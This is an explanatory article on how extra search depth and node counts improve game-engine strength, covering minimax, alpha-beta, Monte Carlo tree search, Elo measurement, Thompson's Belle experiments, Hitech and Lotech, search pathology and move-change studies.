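# Diminishing returns to search depth and node count in game engines

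## How search, playing strength and diminishing returns are measured

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or checkers. Almost every strong engine chooses by search. It generates positions that could follow from the current one, estimates how good they are, and works back to the move that leads to the best outcome. Engines that search more play better, but each doubling of the search usually adds less strength than the one before, which researchers call diminishing returns. They have measured this effect since around 1980, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs set versions of his chess machine Belle against one another at different search depths.

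Measurements since then use different units of search, different opponents and different definitions of "diminishing returns". Most also describe average results, which don't matter to an opponent looking for an engine's mistakes.

### Game trees, minimax and alpha-beta

A game tree represents the possible continuations from the current position, which is its root. Each legal move leads to a new position, and the positions where the search stops are the leaves. A ply is one move by one player, so a White move and Black's reply make two plies. A node is one position that the engine examines. A program can follow every line of tic-tac-toe to the end of the game, but in chess it has to stop somewhere and apply an evaluation, which estimates how good a position is without further search. *Research & Re-search* (Plaat, 1996), a doctoral thesis on search algorithms, lists material, mobility, control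 of the centre, king safety and pawn structure as the usual components of a handwritten chess evaluation.

Minimax is the rule for carrying the leaf values back up to the root. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The positions after A are worth 12 and 15 to White. Black will choose the reply that leaves White with 12, so A is worth 12. The positions after B are worth 10 and 40, so B is worth 10. White should therefore play A, even though the highest leaf value, 40, comes after B.

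Alpha-beta reaches the same answer with less work. The engine searches A first and scores it 12. It then searches B, where the first reply it examines gives 10. Black can now hold White to 10 or less after B, whatever the other reply leads to. That is worse for White than A, so the engine skips the other reply, which leads to the position worth 40.

With w legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, full minimax has to evaluate w^d leaves. If alpha-beta always tries the best move first, it needs only about 2 × w^(d/2). In chess, w is roughly 35, so this ordering cuts a four-ply search from 1.5 million leaves to about 2,450. Plaat calculates that a 1990s machine evaluating a million positions a second could evaluate 180 million positions per move at tournament speed, which is enough for five or six plies without pruning and up to twice that with it.

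The branching factor, b, is how many times larger the search becomes when it goes one ply deeper. In chess, b is about 35 without pruning and about 5.9, the square root of 35, with ideal pruning. Since the number of nodes grows roughly as b^d, where d is the depth in plies, one extra ply requires log2(b) doublings of the search. For b = 6 that is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little under 0.4 of a ply.

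This conversion matters because the older experiments count plies and most newer ones count nodes or time, but it is only approximate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, searches promising lines more deeply and cuts unpromising ones short. A "depth 20" search in such an engine therefore follows some lines much further than others, and it may not match a depth 20 search in another engine.

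Deeper search still relies on estimated values at the leaves. To explain why it helps anyway, Plaat points to the correlation between the value of a position and the values of the positions that follow it. Where that correlation is weak, searching deeper with minimax works badly, which researchers call pathology.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Silver and colleagues described Stockfish mainly to contrast it with their own program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a neural network instead of a handwritten evaluation and does not use alpha-beta. The network outputs a policy, which is a set of probabilities for the next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the game's expected result and serves as the evaluation.

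The search grows a tree one visit at a time. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) breaks a visit into three steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program descends the tree, choosing one move at each node, until it leaves the part it has already built.
2. It adds the new position as a leaf, and the value network evaluates it.
3. It updates the average value of every move on the path it took.

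In the first step the program picks the move with the highest total of

V + c × P × √(visits to the parent node) / (1 + N)

where V is the move's average value so far, P is its policy probability, N is the number of visits it has already had, and c is a constant. A move that the policy favours gets visits early. As N grows the second term shrinks, and further visits depend more and more on whether the average has held up. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits at the root.

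Silver and colleagues call one such pass a simulation, and others call it a playout or a search. Here, "visit" covers all three terms. "No search" means playing the policy's preferred move directly. The search budget is the limit on search for each move, measured in plies, nodes, visits or seconds.

A visit and an alpha-beta node are very different quantities. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. Minimax passes a single value up the tree, so one badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. AlphaZero instead averages evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel. That is a plausible explanation for AlphaZero's success, though the preprint has no experiment that isolates the effect. Averaging also responds slowly to a single refutation among many harmless-looking replies, because the average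 shifts little until enough visits concentrate on the refutation.

### The Elo scale

Playing strength usually comes in Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised the system for human chess players. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Experimenters mostly need the inverse, which turns a match score s into a rating difference:

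d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

A score of 75% gives 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points, whether it came from 75 wins and 25 losses or from 50 wins and 50 draws. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, but with 28 wins and 72 draws it scored 64%, which gives only about 100 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale compared with shogi or Go.

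The formula also turns the same change in score into a larger rating difference when a match is one-sided. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while moving from 95% to 96% adds about 40. A few lucky games in a one-sided match can therefore shift the estimate a lot, which is a good reason to compare players of similar strength.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use the phrase for two claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose an engine gains exactly k Elo points every time its budget N doubles, so that

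rating = a + k × log2(N)

If each doubling of the node count N adds k Elo points, going from 1,000 to 2,000 nodes requires 1,000 extra nodes, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 requires 2,000 for the same gain. Each extra node in the second doubling therefore adds half as much on average, so returns diminish in the everyday sense even though Elo per doubling is constant. In the strict sense, returns diminish only if k falls as N grows. On a chart of Elo against node count with a logarithmic node axis, a constant k produces a straight line, while a falling k produces a curve that bends downward.

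A recent experiment shows both how the distinction works and how hard it is to settle. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports how one chess network, with its weights frozen, scored against the same opponent at five visit budgets. Putting those scores through the inverse formula gives the last two columns:

| Visits | Score | Elo relative to the opponent | Elo per doubling since the previous row |
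|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.318 | −133 | |
| 400 | 0.537 | +26 | 158 |
| 600 | 0.580 | +56 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.662 | +117 | 82 |
| 1,600 | 0.748 | +189 | 107 |

From 400 visits upward, the paper's fitted trend is a gain of about 81 Elo per doubling. At that rate, each extra visit clearly adds less than the one before, since the 400 visits between 400 and 800 add as much Elo as the next 800.

The evidence for the strict claim is much weaker. The first doubling added 158 points and later ones about half that, but the gains per doubling rise from row to row in the middle and deep part of the range, which the paper treats as better resolved. It also describes the individual steps as noisy and the overall trend as more reliable. Five such data points are not enough to distinguish a straight line from a slight curve.

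Converting between plies and doublings can create the same confusion. An engine that gains 200 Elo per ply gains about 77 per doubling if b is 6, but the full 200 if b is 2. If b changes with depth, the gain per doubling of nodes can change even when the gain per ply is constant.

### Whom the engine plays

A measured Elo difference depends on the choice of opponent. The cleanest design is a self-play match between copies of one engine that differ only in search budget, since any difference in score must then come from the budget or from chance. However, both copies share one evaluation function, so if it misjudges some type of position, both sides make the same error and the match may never reveal it. The deeper copy also searches most of the positions the shallower one does, plus others, so its advantage may be larger than it would be against an unrelated engine.

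Matches against other engines avoid some of this. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* recommends playing a very large number of games, with both colours, against a wide range of opponents and with equal time for each side. A rating estimated from 100 games can easily be off by tens of points. Because the number of games matters more than their length, developers play very fast games, as on Fishtest, the Stockfish project's testing system. According to the wiki, however, relative strength doesn't carry over strictly from one time control to another. This is a minor problem for someone testing a small change to an engine, but a bigger one for anyone measuring returns to search, because they need to vary thinking time.

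Ratings against humans are easy for outsiders to understand because they correspond to levels such as "master" or "grandmaster". They were the natural measure when people could still beat the machines. But a human scores close to zero against a modern engine, and at such scores the Elo formula turns small random variations in results into large differences in rating. Elo ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so the 700-point gap between a 3,500 on an engine list and a 2,800 on the World Chess Federation's list isn't meaningful.

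All three methods assume that players can be placed on a single scale and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If B is 100 points above A, and C is 100 points above B, then C should score 76% against A. Experimenters rely on this whenever they add up the rating gaps from matches between neighbouring budgets. According to the subtitle of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), real-world games are transitive but not additive, meaning that the order of the players can be right even when the gaps don't add up.

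Sometimes Elo ratings can't even put players in the right order, because A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites such cycles among Go programs and in records of human chess. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a particularly stark example in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time. KataGo beats professionals, but the program loses to amateurs, so no Elo ratings for the program, KataGo and the amateurs can fit all the results.

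### Average strength, worst-case errors and exploitability

Elo curves measure average-case strength, which is a player's expected result against a given set of ordinary opponents. A worst-case error is the most damaging mistake that an opponent could provoke. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, observed that practical strength depends mainly on the quality of a player's worst moves. But a rating can reflect only the bad moves that opponents in the pool provoke.

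Exploitability measures how a player does against the best possible opponent, rather than against a pool of opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the value of the game minus the player's result against a best response, averaged over the two seats. The value of the game is the result that perfect play guarantees, and a best response is the strategy that does the most damage to that particular player. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

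In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, a player who always plays rock wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%, for an average of +0.4 per round. A player who chooses uniformly at random averages 0. Judged on these results, the rock player is better, but it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1 per round, the maximum, while the random player's is 0.

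Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both quantities with a population of 43 programs, most of them from old programming competitions. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds:

| Player | Average result against the population | Loss to its worst opponent in the population |
|---|---|---|
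| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Shofar | +152 | 17 |
| PhasenBott | +232 | 112 |
| Greenberg | +288 | 4 |

The random player's 9 is an artefact of taking the maximum over noisy results. PhasenBott does much better than Shofar on average but much worse against its toughest opponent. Greenberg leads on both measures, so a program need not sacrifice one for the other. The last column gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, since a tougher opponent may exist outside the population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420.

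Exploitability is a less informative measure in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. Nobody can compute the exact best response in games this large, so they train an approximate one and see how difficult the training is.

Wang and colleagues did the same with KataGo, calling the attacking program the adversary and its fixed target the victim. They track how often the adversary wins and how much computation it needed. A winning adversary puts a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but a failed attack proves little because a better one may exist. Researchers can also measure the adversary's win rate as the victim's search budget rises. The rate at which the victim's results improve is its inference-compute robustness.

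## Thompson's Belle experiments and the first forecasts, 1978 to 1990

Around 1980, designers of chess machines wanted to know how much better their programs would play on faster hardware. Games against people provided little evidence. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that there are records of at most a dozen games between humans and any major version of a machine under standard tournament conditions. Researchers therefore compared different programs at first, and then played one program against itself.

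### Newborn's rule

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the first attempts to relate computing power to playing strength to 1978, when Gillogly and Newborn worked on the problem independently. Gillogly drew a "technology curve" of playing strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale. Newborn counted the nodes that chess programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament results. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. A brute-force program searches every legal move to the same depth, except where alpha-beta proves that a move can't affect the result.

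Since an extra ply costs log2(b) doublings, a branching factor of 5.5 gives

gain per ply = 100 × log2(5.5) ≈ 246

which people rounded to 250.

Newborn's rule came from comparing different programs, and the faster ones usually had newer software too. Early versions of Northwestern University's Chess 4 series, the leading programs of the 1970s, played at about 1600. Chess 4.6 reached about 1900 on a much faster computer, the CDC Cyber 176. By Newborn's rule, those 300 points would correspond to an eightfold increase in speed, but its programmers had also been improving the software for years, and we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed. Levy and Newborn later plotted the best tournament performances against the calendar year, which mixes in even more causes.

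### Thompson's two experiments

Thompson avoided this problem by changing only the search depth. He used Belle, a machine he had built with his Bell Labs colleague Joe Condon, which suited the experiment because it relied on brute force and fast hardware. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle searched 200 positions a second in its original software version and about 160,000 in the final machine. That increase is 9.6 doublings, or about 960 points by Newborn's rule.

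In Thompson's first experiment, one copy of Belle searched P plies and an otherwise identical copy searched P + 1. They played 20 games for each P from 3 to 7, for a total of 100 games. He published the results in 1982 as *Computer Chess Strength*. The four-ply version scored 16 points out of 20 against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version. The Elo formula converts these scores of 80% and 72.5% into gains of 241 and 168 points.

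Heinz gives the average over all five matches as 246 points per ply, almost exactly what Newborn's rule predicts. Since the first two matches averaged only about 205, the other three must have averaged about 270. If anything, the later plies were worth more than the earlier ones. But if the five-ply version had won just one of the games it lost, its gain would have risen from 168 points to 215, so 20 games were far too few to establish a trend.

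The second experiment was larger and went one ply deeper. Six versions of Belle, searching from four to nine plies, played 20-game matches against each other, for a total of 300 games. Each version's rating therefore depended on 100 games, although the match between the four-ply and nine-ply versions was so one-sided that it could add little information. Condon and Thompson reported the results in their 1983 chapter *Belle*. The average gain was 217 rating points per ply.

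Heinz summarises these results as an almost linear increase of roughly 200 rating points per ply. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) similarly cites several chess experiments as indicating constant improvement, with the deeper program scoring roughly 80%. Condon and Thompson were more cautious, writing that Newborn's relation held between four and six plies, the range of the programs he had studied, but that ratings grew more slowly than predicted beyond that range.

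The results of the second experiment favour Condon and Thompson's reading. At the predicted 250 points per ply, the nine-ply version should have finished 1,250 points above the four-ply version. The actual average of 217 points per ply put it only about 1,085 points above. If the first two steps each added at least 250 points, the last three averaged no more than 195. "About 200 points per ply" is a fair description of the average, but the deeper plies added less than the shallower ones.

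Newborn read the results the same way in his 1997 book *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, noting that Belle's improvement fell away from a straight line above a rating of about 2000. His own comparison of different programs stayed almost linear up to about 2500, possibly because the stronger programs also had better software, while every version of Belle had the same evaluation.

Regan says that Thompson's second experiment found diminishing returns beyond a depth of seven plies. Heinz sees only a slight hint of them, from six plies onwards, and calculates that the matches were too small to establish the effect. Together, Thompson's two experiments provide good evidence that an extra ply was worth a lot at these depths, but much weaker evidence that its value was falling.

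In 1985, Newborn tried a method that needed less computation because it did not require playing games. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when its preferred move changed. Frequent changes suggest that deeper search is still helping, but only if a new choice is usually better than the old one. His data closely matched Thompson's match results, although counting changes gives a switch between two equally good moves the same weight as the discovery of a checkmate.

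In 1988, Szabo and Szabo tested time handicaps by having their program TechMate play itself on two Atari ST home computers with different amounts of time per move. Over 6,882 games, it gained an average of 156 points per doubling of time, more than 50% above the 100 points predicted by Newborn's rule. The gains seemed to shrink slightly at longer times, but that part of the experiment had too few games to be reliable. TechMate's average is a good reason to doubt that 100 points per doubling was a constant of chess rather than a rough average for certain programs at certain speeds.

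### What the forecasters expected

Most people wanted to know when a machine would beat the world champion. A forecaster could take a machine's current rating, assume a gain per doubling or per ply, and work out how much more search it needed. Small differences in the assumed gain led to large differences in the predicted date.

Thompson recalled in 2005 that he had roughly calculated in the early 1980s that a world-class machine would need to search 12 or 13 plies. Belle, which searched about eight plies, earned a US master rating of about 2200 in 1983. The highest rating of Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, was 2785. At 250 points per ply, a machine like Belle would have needed between two and three extra plies to reach Fischer's level. Thompson allowed four or five, which implies a gain of only about 115 to 145 points per ply, so his forecast included a considerable slowdown. He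 also remembered that the curve was still steep at the time, so nobody could tell where it would level off.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came close to this forecast. Regan describes a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts Deep Blue at 13 plies. Thompson gave his account after the match, so he may have remembered his forecast as more accurate than it was.

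Panelists at a 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery disagreed about when a computer would become the unassailed expert at chess. Marsland (1991) records their answers in *Computer Chess and Search*. Newborn said it would take five years. Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt, who wrote leading chess programs, said it would happen at about the end of the century. Thompson called it inevitable but gave no date, and Marsland said never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill.

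Newborn's five-year forecast period ended in 1989. That August, Carnegie Mellon University's Deep Thought won a $10,000 prize for being the first program to reach a US rating of 2500. It lost both its games against Kasparov. Scherzer and Hyatt's forecast was the most accurate of those that gave a date, since Kasparov lost to Deep Blue 13 years after the panel. Marsland recalls a general feeling in 1984 that a realistic challenge would come in the first quarter of the 21st century, so most people at the panel were somewhat too pessimistic.

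By 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Thought's designers, strongly advocated a straight-line forecast. He and his colleagues projected that a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, and some lines extended beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Moravec's chart shows Deep Thought II, the improved version of the early 1990s, with a rating of nearly 2700 at 11 plies. To reach 3400 with three or four more plies, a machine would have to gain about 200 points per ply, with hardly any slowdown.

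Deep Blue appears well below that line. Moravec gives it 2700 to 2750 at 13 plies, where constant gains of 200 points would have put it near 3100. Deep Blue's rating depended on very few games, which weakens this evidence against the projection. Regan instead estimated its strength from the quality of its moves, at 2850 for the 1997 match, give or take 190. Even the top of that range is slightly below 3100. The comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from diminishing returns, because the two machines differed in more than depth and Deep Blue's rating came from play against humans, while the 200 points per ply came mainly from self-play.

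Thompson had become more confident by May 1990. He wrote in a preface that chess was steadily giving way to technology, and that the strongest programs had no real secrets but applied known techniques intensively (Thompson 1990).

### Hitech and Lotech

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that more search would be enough. His machine Hitech combined fast hardware with an elaborate evaluation, and in 1988 it became the first machine recognised as having passed a 2400 rating. In 1990, Berliner and colleagues published *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, which tested search and knowledge together. They made a second program, Lotech, by removing some of Hitech's chess knowledge.

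Each program played at six depths, from four to nine plies. Heinz reports that all 12 versions played one another in 16-game matches, for 1,056 games in total. Unlike Thompson's experiments, this design let Berliner's team see whether a program with more knowledge gained more or less from an extra ply, and how many extra plies a program with less knowledge needed to catch up.

Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply, and Lotech gained 232. The following table compares these figures with the earlier ones. For each experiment, one column is a measurement and the other is an estimate that assumes a branching factor of 5.5, which won't have been exactly right for every program.

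| Program | Games per match | Elo per ply | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's rule | | 246 (converted) | 100 |
| Belle, first experiment | 20 | 246 | 100 (converted) |
| Belle, second experiment | 20 | 217 | 88 (converted) |
| TechMate | 32 to 1,367 | 384 (converted) | 156 |
| Hitech | 16 | 195 | 79 (converted) |
| Lotech | 16 | 232 | 94 (converted) |

Hitech's smaller gain per ply makes sense if knowledge and search are partial substitutes. A program whose evaluation penalises a weak king may reject a move at once, while a simpler program needs several more plies to find the attack that punishes it. Extra plies then help the simpler program more. The difference of 37 points per ply between the two programs could easily be chance, since each match had only 16 games. If the averages are accurate, Lotech was about 185 points closer to Hitech at nine plies than at four.

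Heinz also finds possible signs of diminishing returns from six plies onwards, but no clear trend at the greatest depths. Tactical sufficiency, an idea from this period, is one explanation for such a slowdown. A tactic is a short forced sequence that wins material or gives checkmate. While both searches are shallow, a program that sees two plies further than its opponent will win many games through tactics alone. Once both programs can see nearly all the tactics that come up in ordinary games, the extra plies win fewer games and long-term judgement decides more.

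Berliner and colleagues concluded, in an abstract quoted by Regan, that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. Once one program had a sufficient advantage in knowledge, its opponent could not make up for it with small increases in depth. They also concluded that deeper search with the existing level of knowledge would not lead to world championship chess in the foreseeable future.

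The first of these conclusions fits the numbers. Hitech gained 195 points per ply, more than a fifth below the rule's 250, and Belle's second experiment also fell short. Self-play may also have inflated these gains, so a forecast of human ratings could miss by more. Heinz cites the Hitech paper on the unresolved question of whether self-play inflates rating differences.

The forecast about the world championship is much harder to assess, because it was about search without more knowledge, and Deep Blue's designers improved its evaluation as well as its search. Berliner and colleagues do look too pessimistic, since Deep Blue searched deeper than Hitech and beat Kasparov seven years later. Regan places the outcome between their projection and Hsu's.

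Earlier evidence had favored depth over knowledge. Belle beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs with a selective search, in a playoff for the 1980 computer world championship. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. A single playoff is weak support for such a general claim. The result is also compatible with the Hitech results, since a large advantage in depth may overcome a gap in knowledge that one or two extra plies cannot.

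### Why deeper search can make decisions worse

In all these experiments, looking further ahead helped on average. In the same years, Dana Nau, Don Beal and Judea Pearl showed that in some mathematical models of games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions worse unless the search reaches the end of the game. Plaat links this pathology to weak correlation between neighbouring positions.

Suppose, for example, that every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluation gets 10% of positions wrong, and its errors are independent. The leaf values are also independent, so knowing that one leaf is won provides no information about the leaf next to it.

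A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A one-ply search classifies it as lost only if the evaluation is right about both, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The search therefore misclassifies 19% of lost positions, compared with 10% for the evaluation alone.

The search does better in won positions, but not by enough to compensate. Let p be the share of positions that are won for the player to move. A position is lost only when both of its successors are won for the opponent, so if p is the same at every ply, then

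p = 1 − p²

and p is about 0.618. In this model, 76% of won positions have only one winning move. If the evaluation misjudges the position after that move, the search will usually miss the win. The error rate in won positions falls only from 10% to 7.1%, and the error rate over all positions rises to 11.7%.

Repeating the calculation gives an overall error rate of 14.1% at two plies, 16.0% at three and 19.3% at four. Minimax works correctly throughout, but it selects the highest and lowest of several unreliable values, which are often the ones with errors.

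The result reverses when related positions have related values. At the opposite extreme, one player is winning in every position that can follow from the root. Assume that half of all roots are won for the player to move and that the evaluation still gets 10% of positions wrong. A won position now has two winning moves, so the search misses the win only if it misjudges both. The overall error rate falls to 2.8% after two plies and 0.3% after four. This model is also unrealistic, since no choice of move could change the result, but it shows that the independent leaf values caused the harm in the first model.

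Real games lie between these extremes. A chess player who is a queen ahead will still be a queen ahead after most pairs of moves, so neighbouring leaves tend to favour the same side. Nau tested this explanation with an artificial game in which each move has a random value of +1 or −1, and the sum along the path decides the winner. Leaves close together in the tree share most of their path, so their totals are similar. Deeper search helped in this game but hurt in a similar one with independent leaf values.

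Pearl pointed to a second protection. Some lines in real games end early, for example in checkmate, and a deeper search finds more of these endings, so it can replace more estimates with exact results.

These explanations fit the chess experiments, but search can still go wrong in individual positions. Marsland describes one such failure, the horizon effect, in which a program makes delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond its maximum depth. In his example, a bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal and Black can't save it. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn, and when the bishop captures that pawn, Black can block with another. Four such blocks and four captures use up an eight-ply search, so a program that then checks only captures may conclude that it has saved the queen for four pawns. It then starts giving the pawns away and loses the queen as well.

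## The search for statistical proof, 1997 to 2013

By the mid-1990s, most researchers expected an extra ply to be worth less at greater depths, but they couldn't find the effect in match results. In self-play matches up to nine plies, the program that searched one ply deeper usually scored between 70% and 80%, with no clear decline. Hitech's results, which Bob Hyatt posted in the newsgroup thread *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999), are typical. The five-ply version scored 13.5 points out of 16 against the four-ply version, and the deeper side scored 12, 12, 13 and 13 points in the next four matches between neighbouring depths.

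Newer experiments gave similar results. In 1994, Peter Mysliwietz tested Zugzwang, a program that ran on many processors at once, by repeatedly doubling its search speed. It gained an average of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. In 1997, The Turk, a program by Yngvi Björnsson and Andreas Junghanns, gained about 200 points per ply, and the scores of the deeper-searching side rose from six plies onwards. Heinz reanalysed all the published chess experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences in strength reliably.

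### How many games a match needs

If a program scores s in a match of n games without draws, the standard error of its score is

√(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At a score of 75%, each percentage point is worth about 9.3 Elo points, which gives these margins:

| Games | Margin in score (percentage points) | Margin in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±19.0 | ±176 |
| 80 | ±9.5 | ±88 |
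| 1,050 | ±2.6 | ±24 |
| 3,000 | ±1.5 | ±14 |

Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and The Turk's had 80. The Elo margins are approximate because Elo differences are not proportional to scores. For 20 games, the score range of 56% to 94% corresponds to a gain of 42 to 477 Elo points.

Testing for diminishing returns is harder still, because it requires comparing two matches, each with its own error. The margin on the difference between two 20-game matches is about ±249 points, which is larger than the value of a ply. Even with 3,000 games in each match, the margin is about ±20. If the value of a ply falls by 15 or 20 points at each step, an experimenter needs thousands of games per match and several depths to see the trend.

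### Why chess hid the effect

Junghanns and colleagues compared chess with checkers and Othello, where their group at the University of Alberta had found that extra plies brought diminishing gains. The checkers program Chinook played versions of itself that searched two plies less deeply, from 7 plies against 5 up to 21 against 19. The Othello program Keyano searched up to 11 plies, and the researchers recorded its winning margin in discs as well as its wins.

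Fierz (2003) calculated in a forum post that the 40-game checkers matches had margins of error of five or six percentage points, too wide to establish the decline. But he also repeated the experiment and thought the conclusion was correct.

Junghanns and colleagues looked at chess programs' decisions as well as their results. They counted how often an extra ply changed the chosen move, and how often that change also shifted the evaluation by more than a given threshold. The threshold let them give less weight to a switch between nearly equal moves than to the discovery of a much better one. These measures gave statistically significant evidence of diminishing returns, while the winning percentages from the same data did not. Junghanns summarised the outcome in a newsgroup discussion started by Jouni Uski.

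They argued that chess programs still made so many errors at depths up to nine plies that the deeper program kept finding chances to win. The games were also long, averaging 80 to 110 moves, which gave the shallower program many opportunities to make mistakes.

A simple model shows how this can hide a slowdown. Suppose the first serious error decides the game, and the shallower program is three times as likely to make it. Suppose also that each extra ply halves both programs' error rates. If a game without a serious error counts as a draw, the deeper program's score is as follows:

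| Chance of a serious error per move (shallower, deeper) | Score over 80 moves | Score over 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 2% | 75% | 70% |
| 3%, 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 1.5%, 0.5% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.75%, 0.25% | 64% | 55% |

The first halving of the error rates lowers the score by only one point in the long games, because nearly all of them still contain a serious error, but by six points in the short games. Junghanns and colleagues made a similar comparison with real games, plotting the winning percentages after 10 to 50 moves alongside the final results.

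The explanation also implies that, as Junghanns wrote, the worse a program's chess knowledge is, the more it benefits from search and the later diminishing returns appear. He declined to use the Hitech and Lotech matches as evidence for this because each match had only 16 games and one crucial data point was an estimate.

Junghanns and Schaeffer's *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997) applied another measure to all three games and called the apparently linear results in chess misleading. Heinz agreed that raw scores from short matches were not enough to answer the question, but doubted that the group's claims would hold up under rigorous statistical testing.

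### How often one more ply changes the move

Counting how often a program changes its chosen move as it searches deeper takes much less computing time than playing thousands of games. Chess programs normally use iterative deepening, searching to one ply, then two, then three, and so on, so an experimenter can search a position once and record the preferred move at each depth. Newborn had done this with Belle in 1985. In 1997, he and Hyatt published *Crafty Goes Deep*, in which Hyatt's program Crafty searched 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies.

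Hyatt and Newborn (1997) found that when their program, Crafty, searched one ply deeper, its best move changed in around 15% to 17% of searches from 9 plies to 14, although they had expected the rate to keep falling. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and found that the two programs' best moves changed in an average of 16% of searches at 11 to 14 plies. He later took DarkThought to 16 plies, where the rate was still roughly 15%.

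The rates for the 106 opening positions in the test set, which Heinz (1999) gives in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, show the general shape:

| Depth in plies | DarkThought changed its move | Crafty changed its move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 32.1% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 29.2% | 19.8% |
| 12 | 17.9% | 22.6% |
| 14 | 13.2% | 19.8% |

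Both programs changed their moves much less often at 14 plies than at three. With 106 positions, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the gap between the programs at 14 plies could be due to chance.

These rates are only a proxy for playing strength, because a new choice isn't always better than the old one. In *Experimental Results*, Heinz (1999) therefore also recorded whether each new choice was "fresh", meaning that the program had not preferred it at any earlier depth, and whether the program had returned to its choice from two plies earlier. Such returns often happen when several moves have nearly equal scores, and when evaluations swing between odd and even depths.

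At 11 plies, DarkThought changed its move in 20 of the 106 opening positions (19%). Eleven of those changes were returns to its choice at nine plies, and only three (3% of positions) were to moves it had not chosen at any shallower depth.

The choice of test positions also affects the rate. Heinz (1999) reports in *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* that fresh moves at 9 to 14 plies were more common in middlegame positions than elsewhere. Heinz (1999) also finds in *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* that the back-and-forth changes became less common with fewer pieces on the board.

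Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, reported a much lower rate in *The law of diminishing returns* (2002). From 16 plies onwards, Rebel found a new best move less than 2% of the time, compared with DarkThought's 15% at 16 plies. Position type may help explain the difference. Heinz searched every position to the same depth, whereas Rebel's figures covered whatever iterations it had completed. If Rebel reached 16 plies mainly in simple or forced positions, that alone would make its rate low.

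Guid and Bratko (2007) examined these influences on a much larger scale, running three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depended on the value of the position (how far ahead one side was) and on the quality of the program's evaluation. There is therefore no single rate at which deeper search stops changing moves, and the same program can produce a different curve on a test set with more one-sided positions.

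The effect of evaluation quality fits Junghanns's argument about knowledge. Sadikov and Bratko had already reported in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* (2006) that the amount of knowledge in a program affects when diminishing returns begin.

### Heinz's 17,150 games

In February 1999, Henri Arsenault proposed a self-play experiment to the newsgroup. Fritz, a commercial chess program, would play itself at increasing depths, with one side always searching one ply deeper. The winning percentages would show whether the extra ply helped less as depth increased. He guessed that 16 games per match would be enough for 95% confidence, but Heinz replied that it would take at least 500 to 1,000. Fritz also couldn't play matches against itself at fixed depths, as the experiment required.

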